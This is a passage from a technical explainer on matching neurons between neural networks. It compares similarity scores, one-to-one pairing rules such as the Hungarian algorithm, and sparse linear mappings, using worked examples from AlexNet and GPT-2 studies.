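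A histogram estimate of mutual information is too high on average, because it can't be negative and random unevenness in the histogram looks like a weak relation. For two independent neurons with 21 bins each, $2N$ times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 × 20 = 400 degrees of freedom, whose mean is 400. With $N$ = 60,000 samples, the average estimate is therefore 400 / 120,000 = 0.0033 nats, when the true value is 0. A correlation of about 0.08 between normally distributed neurons gives the same mutual information. This bias makes no difference to a strong match, but with 100 bins per neuron it would be 0.08 nats, equivalent to a correlation of 0.39.

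Mutual information scores also aren't comparable across neurons. A neuron's score can't exceed the entropy of its own binned activations, which is small for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron is silent on 95% of samples and its firings fall in one bin, even a perfect copy scores only 0.20 nats. Two always-active, normally distributed neurons that correlate at 0.7 score about 0.34. Ranking pairs by mutual information can therefore rank a mediocre match between frequently active neurons above a perfect match between rarely active ones.

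Percentile bins further reduce the measured mutual information for rare features. The two neurons in the earlier example, which fire on the same 1% of tokens, have a true mutual information of 0.056 nats. With 5% bins, their firings fall into the same top bin as their strongest weak activity, and the measured value drops to about 0.011 nats. The special bin for silence prevents this only if silent neurons output exactly zero, as ReLU units do but GPT-2's neurons rarely do.

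Li and colleagues found that seven of the eight best pairs in AlexNet's first layer were the same under mutual information as under correlation, and concluded that correlation is an adequate measure. They had also plotted the joint activations of some example pairs from conv1 and conv2 over 5,000 images and found simple shapes. The mutual information comparison was small. Their published code loads mutual information for one pair of networks and two layers, conv1 and conv2, takes each unit's highest-scoring partner, and displays the eight best and eight worst pairs. The eight best pairs in conv1 cover 8 of its 96 units, and AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,376 units in all.

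Any sensible score will be high for two units that respond almost identically, so the two scores' agreement on the eight best pairs is weak evidence about units with a correlation near 0.5. The classification of those units decides the matching fraction, but nobody has shown that the two scores agree on them, or in the middle layers of AlexNet, where the best correlations are lowest. The check also does not carry over to language models, whose universal neurons fire rarely.

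### Ranks and overlaps

The Spearman rank correlation replaces each activation with its rank among that neuron's activations, then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. A single enormous activation has limited influence because it counts only as the top rank. The rank correlation is also 1 whenever one neuron's activation always increases with the other's, even if the relation isn't a straight line. For example, if neuron A's activations on five inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and neuron B's are 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000, the Pearson correlation is 0.76 and the rank correlation is 1.

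Another option is to mark each neuron as active or inactive on every sample and measure how much the two active sets overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of samples on which both neurons are active by the number on which at least one is. It is easy to interpret and needs one bit per activation, but it requires a cut-off for "active" and ignores how strongly a neuron fires above it. Its scale also differs from the correlation's. The two rarely firing neurons from the previous section, which coincide on half their firings, have a correlation of 0.5 but a Jaccard index of 0.33, because if each fires on 100 samples and they share 50, at least one fires on 150. They would have to coincide on two-thirds of their firings to reach a Jaccard index of 0.5.

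The table compares the scores on three pairs of neurons. The third pair is two ReLU neurons with opposite incoming weights and no bias, so one fires exactly when the other is silent. Their input is normally distributed. The mutual information values are exact, so they have no binning error.

| Pair | Pearson | Rank | Mutual information | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strong firings on 1% of tokens, unrelated weak activity | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1 (active above 5) |
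| B fires only in the middle of A's range | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.5 (active above 0) |
| Opposite ReLU neurons | −0.47 | −0.86 | 0.69 | 0 (active above 0) |

The top row shows why rank correlation is a poor choice for sparse neurons. Each token counts equally, so the meaningless order of the 99% of activations that are weak outweighs the 1% on which the neurons agree. If the activation function set these weak activations to exactly zero, they would tie and the rank correlation would be close to 1. Rank correlation is more useful as a second check on neurons that are active most of the time, or when a few extreme samples may be producing a high Pearson score.

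### Activation regions

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) scores two ReLU neurons by how much their activation regions overlap. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary in its input space, and Kutomanov calls that side its activation region. Because the volume of the overlap is impractical to compute in many dimensions, the method uses sample inputs. For each neuron, it records one bit per sample, 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and then takes the Jaccard index of the two bit strings.

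It compresses each string with MinHash to avoid comparing long strings. A hash function assigns a pseudo-random number to every sample, and the method stores the smallest number among each neuron's active samples. The stored numbers for two neurons match with a probability equal to the neurons' Jaccard index, so the share of matches over many hash functions estimates the index. With 512 functions and 4 bytes per value, each neuron needs 2 kilobytes. The values for all neurons in GPT-2 medium would take about 200 megabytes, compared with 39 gigabytes for a full matrix of correlations between two such models. The standard error of the estimate is at most 0.022.

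Kutomanov argues for regions mainly because they are stable. A tiny change in the weights moves a region only slightly, but it can reverse the order of two similar neurons in methods that sort neurons by bias or mean activation. This is a fair objection to sorting but a weak one to correlation, which also changes only slightly when the weights do. Correlation keeps the strength of the activations, which the bits discard.

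The evidence so far is a toy experiment. Kutomanov trained two networks with 32 hidden neurons to decide whether a point in the plane lies inside an ellipse, and both reached about 99% accuracy. On 16,000 sample points, with neurons paired one to one, the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the index) was 0.156 when computed exactly and 0.170 when estimated by MinHash. The exact and MinHash versions agreed on 28 of the 32 pairs, and the other four pairs were all poor, with distances above 0.3. Because both neurons of a pair receive the same two coordinates and the samples cover the plane evenly, the experiment doesn't test deep layers or rare features.

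For a layer with 2,048 neurons and 512 inputs, Kutomanov recommends about 2 million samples to bring every neuron's estimated firing rate within 5 percentage points of the truth. For neurons fixed before sampling, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the same guarantee with about 2,600 samples. Neither sample size is a safe guide for sparse neurons, because an error of 5 points is too large for a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs.

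### Comparing weights

A score can also come from the weights, without any data. The cosine similarity of two weight vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, such as (2, −1) and (4, −2), and the arbitrary scale of ReLU neurons does not affect it.

In a first layer, the cosine between two neurons' incoming weights equals the correlation between their pre-activations if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Pixels are correlated, so the cosine can be wrong for images. For example, two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two neighbouring pixels have a cosine of 0, but if the pixels have a correlation of 0.9, so do the pre-activations. The cosine also leaves out the bias, so it can't distinguish a neuron that fires often from one that fires only on extreme inputs.

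Deeper layers have the reordering problem already described, and language models such as GPT-2 have a related one. Their neurons read from and write to a running list of numbers that all layers share, and the meaning of each position in the list depends on the seed, so weight vectors from two seeds are not directly comparable. A neuron's outgoing weights can instead be expressed as an effect on each token in the vocabulary, because the vocabulary is the same for every seed. Gurnee and colleagues computed these effects and found neurons including one that raises the model's scores for the years between 1700 and 2050. They used the effects to classify neurons and to compare whole layers across seeds, but not to pair individual neurons.

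Within one network, weights can distinguish neurons whose activations are nearly the same. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium that respond to the first token of each text, and many other groups with nearly the same activations. When they compared weights, they found very few true duplicates. Two neurons whose activations have a correlation near 1 may therefore play different roles in the network, which an activation score can't show.

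### Negative correlations

Studies differ on whether two neurons with a strong negative correlation, such as −0.9, count as a match. Li and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues keep the sign, so each neuron's best partner is the one with the largest positive correlation. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert* (2018) also keeps the sign. It ranks neurons in translation and language models by their highest correlation with any neuron in another model, on the hypothesis that important neurons recur across models. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses the largest absolute correlation instead, so a negative correlation counts as much as a positive one of the same size. With this method, more interpretable neurons had higher scores in all twelve comparisons among four image models and in both directions between the visual neurons of two macaques. The relationship also held in small language models,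 but was weaker.

Whether the sign of the score matters depends on the activation function. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. The sign is then as arbitrary as the order of the neurons, so the absolute value is the right choice. ReLU lacks this symmetry, so two opposite ReLU neurons respond to different inputs, and a later layer can't replace one with the other. The signed score is therefore suited to judging whether two ReLU networks have the same neuron.

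Opposite neurons may still be worth finding. Gurnee and colleagues describe two neurons in GPT-2 medium whose outgoing weights have a cosine of −0.886. Increasing one neuron's activation made the model's predictions less certain, and increasing the other's had the opposite effect.

The choice affects most matching fractions less than it seems, because the activation function limits how negative a correlation can be. The opposite neurons in the table correlate at −1 before the ReLU but at −0.47 after it, which is below a threshold of 0.5 even in absolute value. The limit is tighter for sparse neurons. Two neurons that each fire on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength and never together, have a correlation of only −0.01.

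## Pairing neurons one to one

A score matrix lists thousands of possible partners for each neuron, and a pairing rule determines which pairs are matches. Researchers mostly use one of four rules. Each rule gives a different result on the made-up matrix below, where a pair must score above 0.6 to count as a match.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
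| A3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

B1 has the highest score in every row, and B3 resembles none of network A's neurons.

### Semi-matching

Semi-matching takes the highest score in each row of the matrix. It pairs A1, A2 and A3 all with B1, at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65, so all three neurons match. The method needs only one pass through the matrix, and the match for each neuron of A doesn't depend on the others.

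The result depends on which network is the reference. Taking the highest score in each column pairs B1 with A1 (0.90), B2 with A1 (0.80), and B3 with A2 (0.20), so two of the three B neurons match.

Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, point out that semi-matching can also leave neurons of the second network unused. This is a serious defect when averaging the weights of two parent networks to produce an offspring, as they did. If we rearranged network B to follow the semi-matching above, it would contain three copies of B1 and neither B2 nor B3, so it would no longer compute the same function.

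Sharing is less of a problem for a matching fraction, which measures the proportion of A's neurons that have a similar neuron in B. If three neurons of A all resemble B1, all three correctly count as matched. The fraction doesn't measure how many different neurons of B A's neurons match.

### Greedy pairing

Greedy pairing finds the highest score in the matrix, pairs those two neurons, deletes their row and column, and repeats. The highest score here is 0.90, so it pairs A1 with B1. The highest remaining score is 0.55, which pairs A3 with B2. That leaves A2 and B3, which pair at 0.20. The total is 1.65, and one of three neurons matches.

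The greedy rule never revises a pair, so once it matches A1 with B1, A2 can score at most 0.30, even though it scored 0.85 with B1. If no score is negative, the greedy total is still at least half the largest total of any one-to-one pairing, because each greedy pair rules out at most two pairs of the best pairing, and neither of those can have a higher score than the greedy pair.

In their published notebook, Li and colleagues use "greedy matching" to mean semi-matching. One of Uriot and Izzo's two methods is closer to the greedy rule described here. It ranks the two layers' shared patterns by strength, pairs the neurons most involved in each pattern, and moves to the next-best pair if a neuron already has a partner.

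### Mutual nearest neighbours

The mutual nearest neighbour rule keeps a pair only if its score is the highest in both its row and its column. A1 and B1 qualify. A2 and A3 both score highest with B1, but B1 scores highest with A1. B2 scores highest with A1, but A1 scores highest with B1. One of three neurons matches, and the result is the same whichever network comes first.

If no scores tie, greedy pairing includes every mutual pair. A mutual pair has the highest score in its row and column, so greedy pairing reaches it before any other pair that would match either neuron. Greedy pairing also matches neurons that the mutual rule leaves unmatched.

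Dravid and colleagues count every mutual pair as a match without requiring a minimum correlation. The highest correlation in any matrix belongs to a mutual pair, so even two unrelated networks produce at least one match, and usually more.

### The one-to-one assignment

A one-to-one assignment gives every neuron its own partner and makes the total score as large as possible. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of neuron $i$ in A with neuron $j$ in B, the assignment is the reordering $\pi$ that maximises

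$$\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

Three neurons can be paired with three others in six ways.

| Partner of A1 | Partner of A2 | Partner of A3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | B2 | B3 | 1.35 |
| B1 | B3 | B2 | 1.65 |
| B2 | B1 | B3 | **1.80** |
| B2 | B3 | B1 | 1.65 |
| B3 | B1 | B2 | 1.50 |
| B3 | B2 | B1 | 1.05 |

The best assignment has a total score of 1.80, from pairs scoring 0.80, 0.85 and 0.15, so two of the three neurons match. It does not pair A1 with B1, the highest-scoring pair in the matrix, because pairing A1 with B2 instead lowers A1's score by only 0.10 and leaves B1 for A2, whose other options score much lower.

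The four rules therefore give three different fractions from the same nine scores.

| Rule | Pairs | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B1 | 3 of 3 |
| One-to-one assignment | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 2 of 3 |
| Greedy pairing | A1–B1, A3–B2, A2–B3 | 1 of 3 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1 | 1 of 3 |

### The Hungarian algorithm

Real layers have too many possible pairings to list. The 96 channels of AlexNet's first layer alone allow about 10^150. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without listing them all.

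The Hungarian algorithm minimises a total cost, so we first convert each score to a cost by subtracting it from 1. Every full pairing uses each row and each column exactly once, so subtracting the same amount from every entry in a row or column lowers the total of every pairing equally and does not change which pairing is best. The algorithm subtracts in this way, keeping all costs at zero or above, until some pairing consists entirely of zeros, at which point no other pairing can have a lower total.

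The table starts with the columns, although textbooks usually start with the rows. Both orders give the same answer, but for this matrix, starting with the rows would finish early and skip some of the steps. Each cell lists the costs for B1, B2 and B3.

| | Costs | Columns reduced | Rows reduced | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0.15 |
| A2 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.50, 0 | 0.05, 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.45, 0 |
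| A3 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.85 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.20, 0 | 0.15, 0.15, 0 |

1. Reduce the columns. Subtract each column's smallest cost (0.10, 0.20 and 0.80) from the whole column.
2. Reduce the rows. Rows A1 and A2 already contain a zero. The smallest cost in row A3 is 0.05, so subtract that from the row.
3. Cover the zeros. Draw lines through whole rows or columns, using as few as possible, until every zero has a line through it. If this takes as many lines as there are rows, a pairing made of zeros exists and the algorithm stops. Here, two lines are enough, one through row A1 and one through column B3. A2 and A3 each have their only zero in column B3, and they can't both use it.
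4. Adjust. Find the smallest cost without a line through it, which is 0.05 (A2 with B1). Subtract it from every cost without a line, and add it to every cost where two lines cross, which here is only A1 with B3. This is the same as subtracting 0.05 from rows A2 and A3 and adding 0.05 to column B3, so the best pairing is still the best.
5. Cover the zeros again, and repeat the adjustment if there are still too few lines. This time, covering them takes three lines, so the algorithm stops. A3's only zero is with B3, which leaves A2 with B1 and A1 with B2.

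The steps have subtracted a total of 1.20 from the cost of every pairing, and no pairing can have a cost below 1.20. The chosen pairs have a total cost of 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.85 = 1.20, so they are optimal.

### What the assignment costs to compute

The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the layer's width, so matching a layer twice as wide takes about eight times as long. Tatro and colleagues used the algorithm one layer at a time, and Uriot and Izzo judged the computation needed for matching negligible compared with that for training the networks.

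Current software usually uses a faster related algorithm. SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, uses a modified Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, which adds rows to the matching one at a time. If the best partner for the new row is already matched to another row, the algorithm finds the best chain of reassignments that gives every row so far its own partner. In the worst case, the running time still grows with the cube of the layer size, but a layer of 4,096 neurons typically takes seconds or minutes.

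Matching all the neurons of GPT-2 medium in a single assignment would take about 576 times as much arithmetic as solving a separate assignment for each of its 24 layers. It would also require keeping the full matrix of scores in memory, which finding mutual nearest neighbours does not.

### The algorithm behind the AlexNet results

The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm takes a list of allowed pairs and finds the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs, ignoring how good each pair is. Li and colleagues write incorrectly that it finds the pairing with the largest total correlation. If every pair is allowed, as in a full correlation matrix, any of the 10^150 pairings of AlexNet's first layer would be a correct answer.

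NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, has separate functions for finding the largest number of pairs and for finding the full pairing with the smallest total weight. VisuAlgo's *Graph Matching*, a teaching page, advises against using the cubic-time Kuhn–Munkres (Hungarian) algorithm when the pairs have no weights, because it is much slower than the alternatives.

The notebook that Li and colleagues published calls a function named `max_match_order` but doesn't name the function's algorithm. The notebook's output shows that the algorithm used the correlations, because 70 of the 96 units in the first layer got the same partner as under semi-matching. A pairing that ignored the correlations would agree with semi-matching for about one unit.

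The running times in the notebook's log also point to a weighted algorithm, because they grow roughly with the cube of the layer's width. The function took about 11 seconds for 96 channels, 205 to 208 seconds for 256 and 689 to 702 seconds for 384. Cubic scaling from the first time gives about 210 and 710 seconds for the other two. The paper's reference to Hopcroft–Karp is therefore probably a mistake, and the published pairings probably take the correlations into account. With the same scaling, one of AlexNet's fully connected layers, with 4,096 units, would have taken almost ten days, which may be why the notebook stops at the fifth convolutional layer.

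### Where the two rules disagree in AlexNet

The notebook compares semi-matching with the one-to-one assignment for one pair of networks.

| Layer | Units | Mean correlation, semi-matching | Mean correlation, assignment | Units with the same partner | Mean drop where partners differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% | 0.15 |
| conv2 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% | 0.12 |
| conv3 | 384 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% | 0.08 |
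| conv4 | 384 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% | 0.06 |
| conv5 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% | 0.09 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. In conv1, for example, the mean over all units falls by 0.040. The 27% of units whose partner changed account for all of that drop, so they lose 0.15 on average.

Li and colleagues found that the two rules mostly agree for the units with the highest correlations, and that where they disagree, the assigned partner is often much worse. The average drops are fairly modest, which suggests that many units got a partner almost as good as their best one while a smaller number got a much worse one. The averages don't show how many units fall into each group.

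The paper also says that matches are best in conv1 and conv5 and worse in between. The notebook's averages for this pair of networks don't support the claim about conv5, which averages less than conv2 and conv3 under both rules.

Li and colleagues suggest that the large drops occur because two networks may devote different numbers of units to the same features. Suppose one network uses six filters for human faces and the other uses five. One-to-one matching can pair five of the six, but the sixth ends up with an almost unrelated filter.

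In their example, suppose five of the six filters each correlate at 0.8 with their counterparts. The sixth correlates at 0.7 with one of those counterparts and at 0.05 with the best filter still free. Under semi-matching, all six pass a threshold of 0.6 and their mean correlation is 0.78. Under the assignment, five pass and the mean is 0.68. Both results are correct, because every face filter in the first network has a similar filter in the second, but the second network has only five face filters.

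### Forced pairs

A full assignment has to pair every neuron, including those with no real counterpart. If each of two layers has 100 neurons and 30 in each are unique to their network, the assignment pairs the 30 from one layer with the 30 from the other. It always contains 100 pairs, so the number of pairs doesn't measure similarity, and the mean correlation over all pairs mixes good matches with arbitrary ones.

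Applying a threshold after matching removes the forced pairs from the count, but it doesn't undo their effect on the other pairs.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A2 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total correlation of 0.90. The other pairing has a higher total, 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, so the assignment uses it. Neither of its correlations exceeds 0.6, so the matching fraction is zero, even though A1 and B1 correlate at 0.90. The other three rules each count one match.

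A score floor fixes this by letting neurons stay unmatched. The method subtracts the floor from every score, sets negative results to zero, solves the assignment and discards the pairs that score zero. With a floor of 0.6, the only nonzero score left in the matrix above is 0.30, for A1 with B1, so the assignment matches that pair and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched.

Adding $n$ dummy rows and $n$ dummy columns to the score matrix for a layer of $n$ neurons has the same effect. A real neuron scores half the floor with any dummy, and two dummies score zero. Leaving one neuron in each network unmatched then adds exactly the floor to the total, so two neurons are paired only if their score exceeds it. In the example, pairing A1 with B1 and leaving the other two unmatched totals 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.50, more than the 1.05 from the two mediocre pairs. Dummies double the width of the matrix and so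 increase the worst-case running time eightfold, but they allow a different floor for each neuron, such as a higher one for neurons that rarely fire.

The floor also affects which pairs survive. In the three-by-three matrix, a floor of 0.6 keeps A1–B2 and A2–B1 and leaves A3 and B3 unmatched. With a floor of 0.78, A1–B1 exceeds the floor by 0.12, which is more than the other two pairs exceed it by in total (0.02 and 0.07). Only A1–B1 survives, even though both of the other pairs are above the floor.

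The unweighted problem is the right one for finding the largest number of neurons that could each have their own partner above the threshold. In the three-by-three matrix, running Hopcroft–Karp on only the pairs that score above 0.6 finds two pairs. At most two pairs are possible because every allowed pair includes A1 or B1.

That number is the maximum for any one-to-one rule, and semi-matching never counts fewer. If no scores tie, mutual nearest neighbours count at most as many as greedy pairing, which counts at most as many as Hopcroft–Karp. The ordinary assignment can count more than the mutual rule, as in the three-by-three matrix, or fewer, as in the two-by-two.

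### Near-duplicate neurons

Neurons in one network that respond almost identically cause problems for any matching rule that doesn't let neurons share a partner, for example when each network has two near-copies of the same neuron.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| A2 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A1 and B1 are mutual nearest neighbours. A2 scores highest with B1, and B2 scores highest with A1, so the mutual rule leaves both unmatched even though their correlation is 0.90. The other three rules count two matches out of two. The outcome depends on score differences of 0.01 to 0.05, and another sample of inputs could easily change the order of the scores.

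The greedy and assignment rules also lose matches when two networks have different numbers of copies of a neuron. For example, GPT-2 medium has 105 universal neurons that respond to the first token of a text. If another seed had produced only 60, a one-to-one rule would leave at least 45 of the 105 without a suitable partner, a few percent of all the matches that Gurnee and colleagues found in the model. They avoided this loss by using each neuron's highest correlation, which lets several neurons share a partner.

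The other option is to group the duplicates before counting. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier study led by Dravid, does this for image models. It pairs the units of an image generator with those of several models that analyse images, and keeps a generator unit if it has a mutual match in every other model. It then compares the generator's units with one another to find "synonyms", units in one network that express the same concept. Two of the kept units go into the same group if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours within the generator. For the models and datasets tested, about 50 concepts typically remained.

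Grouping changes what the fraction means, because a group of ten copies now counts once. The grouping rule may also group units that have no real synonym, because every unit has five nearest neighbours, however weak the correlation. Requiring a minimum correlation would prevent this.

### Looser mutual rules

The mutual top-k rule keeps a pair if each neuron is among the other's $k$ highest-scoring partners. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary mutual rule. With $k = 2$, it keeps all four possible pairs in the table of near-duplicates, so A2 and B2 are no longer left out.

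In the three-by-three matrix, $k = 2$ gives four pairs: A1–B1, A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B2. The rule compares ranks, so it can reject a pair and accept another with a lower score. It rejects A3–B1, which scores 0.65, because A1 and A2 both score higher with B1. It accepts A3–B2, which scores 0.55, because A3 is among the two neurons that score highest with B2.

A larger $k$ also lets one neuron belong to several pairs, so the number of pairs can exceed the number of matched neurons. Three of the four pairs score above 0.6, but they involve only two of A's three neurons, so the matching fraction is 67%. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of neurons would give 100%. Similarly, Uriot and Izzo report an average of 203 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7 between layers of 512 neurons trained on handwritten digits. That is 40% of the layer only if no two pairs share a neuron.

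*Rosetta Neurons* uses $k = 5$, and Dravid and colleagues use $k = 1$ in their 2026 study, so their match counts aren't comparable. *Rosetta Neurons* argues that keeping only mutual pairs removes noisy matches, because points are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours when they come from the same distribution. That result is about whole populations of points, so it doesn't show that a particular rejected pair was noise. For example, the pair A2 and B2 in the table of near-duplicates was rejected but isn't noise.

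Dravid and colleagues varied $k$ in one series of language model pairs (Pythia with OPT) and one series of vision model pairs (diffusion models with OpenCLIP). Larger values gave more neuron pairs, but the rate at which the number of pairs grew with model size stayed within a narrow range.

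## Matching small groups of neurons with sparse mappings and clusters

One network may use several neurons to compute what another network computes with one. For example, neuron A in the first network fires on three of eight inputs, and the second network has a separate neuron for each of those three inputs.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
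| B1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has a correlation of 0.49 with each of B1, B2 and B3, so with a threshold of 0.5, it has no match under any of the pairing rules in the previous section. Yet A equals B1 + B2 + B3 on every input. In general, a neuron that is the sum of $k$ independent neurons of equal variance has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, which is 0.58 for three neurons and 0.33 for nine.

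### A linear mapping with an L1 penalty

To find such combinations, Li and colleagues trained a mapping layer, which predicts each unit of one network as a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of another. If $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the first network and $y_j$ that of unit $j$ in the second, training looks for the weights $w_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_j \operatorname{mean}\Big(y_j - \sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|.$$

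The first term is the squared prediction error, averaged over samples. The second is the L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Statisticians call this model the LASSO. A one-to-one assignment is the special case in which each row and column of weights contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In a convolutional layer the same weights apply at every position of the image, so the mapping for AlexNet's first layer has 96 × 96 = 9,216 weights.

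Without normalisation, the few units with very large activations would dominate the error, and the mapping would predict them well at the expense of the rest. Li and colleagues therefore gave every channel a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of activations one image produces in that layer (290,400 in conv1). The squared activations for one image then add up to about 1 in every layer, so the same $\lambda$ has roughly the same effect in each.

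The penalty makes many weights exactly zero. Suppose the predicting units are uncorrelated, all units have variance 1, and unit $i$ has a positive correlation $r_i$ with the target. The part of the objective that depends on $w_i$ is $w_i^2 - 2r_iw_i + \lambda w_i$, which is smallest at $w_i = r_i - \lambda/2$. The penalty therefore lowers each weight by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if $r_i$ is less than $\lambda/2$, which removes the unit.

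The table applies this to two target neurons, each with five possible predictors. The first has one main partner, with correlations of 0.80, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. The second is split over three neurons, with correlations of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05. An error of 1 means the mapping predicts nothing.

| $\lambda$ | Main partner: units used | Main partner: error | Split: units used | Split: error |
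|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.23 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.52 | 3 | 0.73 |

As the penalty $\lambda$ rises, the first neuron's mapping goes from dense to one-to-one. The split neuron keeps all three partners until $\lambda$ reaches 1, then loses them all at once.

Part of the rise in error comes from shrinking the weights, and refitting the surviving units without the penalty would remove that part. For the first neuron, refitting the best partner alone gives it a weight of 0.80 and lowers the error from 0.52 to 0.36.

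The number of units a sparse mapping uses is less reliable in real networks because their units are correlated. If two predictors are nearly identical, putting a weight of 0.8 on one or 0.4 on each gives almost the same predictions and about the same sparsity penalty. Small chance differences in the data or training then determine whether the mapping uses one unit or two.

### The mappings between AlexNets

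In conv1, the mapping had a loss of 0.170 with no penalty and 0.172 at a penalty of 10⁻³, where most of its weights were zero. At 10⁻² the loss rose to 0.484. Li and colleagues chose a penalty of 10^−2.6, which gave a loss of 0.235 and used an average of 4.7 of the 96 units to predict each unit. They show two units that can each be predicted from only three others. In conv2, the loss was 0.372 with no penalty and 0.392 at 10⁻³, with an average of 2.5 units used to predict each unit.

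From conv3 up, the loss was 0.434 or more even without a penalty. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not yet fully understand why. The two networks might have learned different things in those layers, or the training might have failed to find a good mapping.

To interpret these losses, we need to know the loss of a mapping that predicts nothing, which is probably about 0.5. A mapping whose weights are all zero would have about that loss if the loss is half the squared error, the standard form in Caffe, the software they used. At the strongest penalty, 10⁻¹, all five layers had losses between 0.477 and 0.517. With 0.5 as the baseline, the losses can be converted to shares of variance explained. The last column squares the mean correlations under semi-matching from the previous section. The mean of the squares can't be smaller than the square of the mean, so each figure in that column is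 a minimum for the share of variance that the single best partner explains on average.

| Layer | Loss, no penalty | Variance explained by the mapping | Variance explained by the best single partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 66% | at least 49% |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 26% | at least 31% |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 13% | at least 23% |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 4% | at least 14% |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 3% | at least 18% |

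The poor fits in the upper layers are weak evidence that the networks differ there, because the mappings had probably not finished training after the 4,500 steps for which the losses are reported. From conv2 up, the mapping explains less than one well-chosen unit does, but a fully trained mapping would explain at least as much, because it could put all its weight on that unit. Adding a penalty of 10⁻⁴ also lowered the loss on every layer, for example from 0.372 to 0.337 in conv2, although a penalty can't reduce a fully trained mapping's error on its training data. Overfitting is unlikely to explain these results, because there are so many samples per weight.

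Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, attribute this to poor local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. The objective above is convex, so it has no such minima, and slow convergence is a likelier explanation. Their remedy, which works in either case, is to calculate the best unpenalised mapping directly by least squares and start any further training from there.

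Csiszárik and colleagues tested how sparse a mapping can be before it stops being useful. They fitted L1-penalised mappings between two small image classifiers with layers of 16 to 64 units, set every weight below 10⁻⁴ to zero, and fed the predicted activations into the remaining layers of the second network. Accuracy fell sharply once about 80–90% of the weights were zero, which leaves each unit with 6 to 13 partners in a 64-unit layer, or 2 to 3 in a 16-unit layer. Accuracy held up better at high sparsity when they trained the mapping to reproduce the second network's outputs instead of its activations. They conclude that the relationship between two layers is usually more complex than a pairing of units. The conv1 mapping with 4.7 partners per unit is about 95% zeros, but nobody has fed its predictions into an AlexNet to see whether the network still works.

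Li and colleagues used their results to address an old debate about whether networks store information in single units (a local code) or spread it over many (a distributed code). They took a good one-to-one match as a sign of a local code and a good prediction from a few units as a sign of a "slightly distributed" code. If predictions had needed every unit, they would have called the code fully distributed. They concluded that the first two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes. The evidence is reasonable for conv1 but thin for conv2, where the chosen mapping explains only about 22% of the variance.

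### Clustering the mapping weights

A mapping gives each unit its own list of partners, and the lists overlap. To turn them into groups, Li and colleagues placed the weight matrix $W$ in a larger matrix that has a row and a column for every unit of both networks:

$$B = \begin{bmatrix} I & W \\ W^\top & I \end{bmatrix}.$$

The blocks marked $I$ hold ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so two units of the same network have no direct link. Hierarchical agglomerative clustering first merges the two units with the largest weight between them. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters with the strongest link, counting a single unit as a cluster. The link between two clusters is the average weight over all pairs of units with one unit from each. Merging the 192 units of two conv1 layers into a single cluster takes 191 merges.

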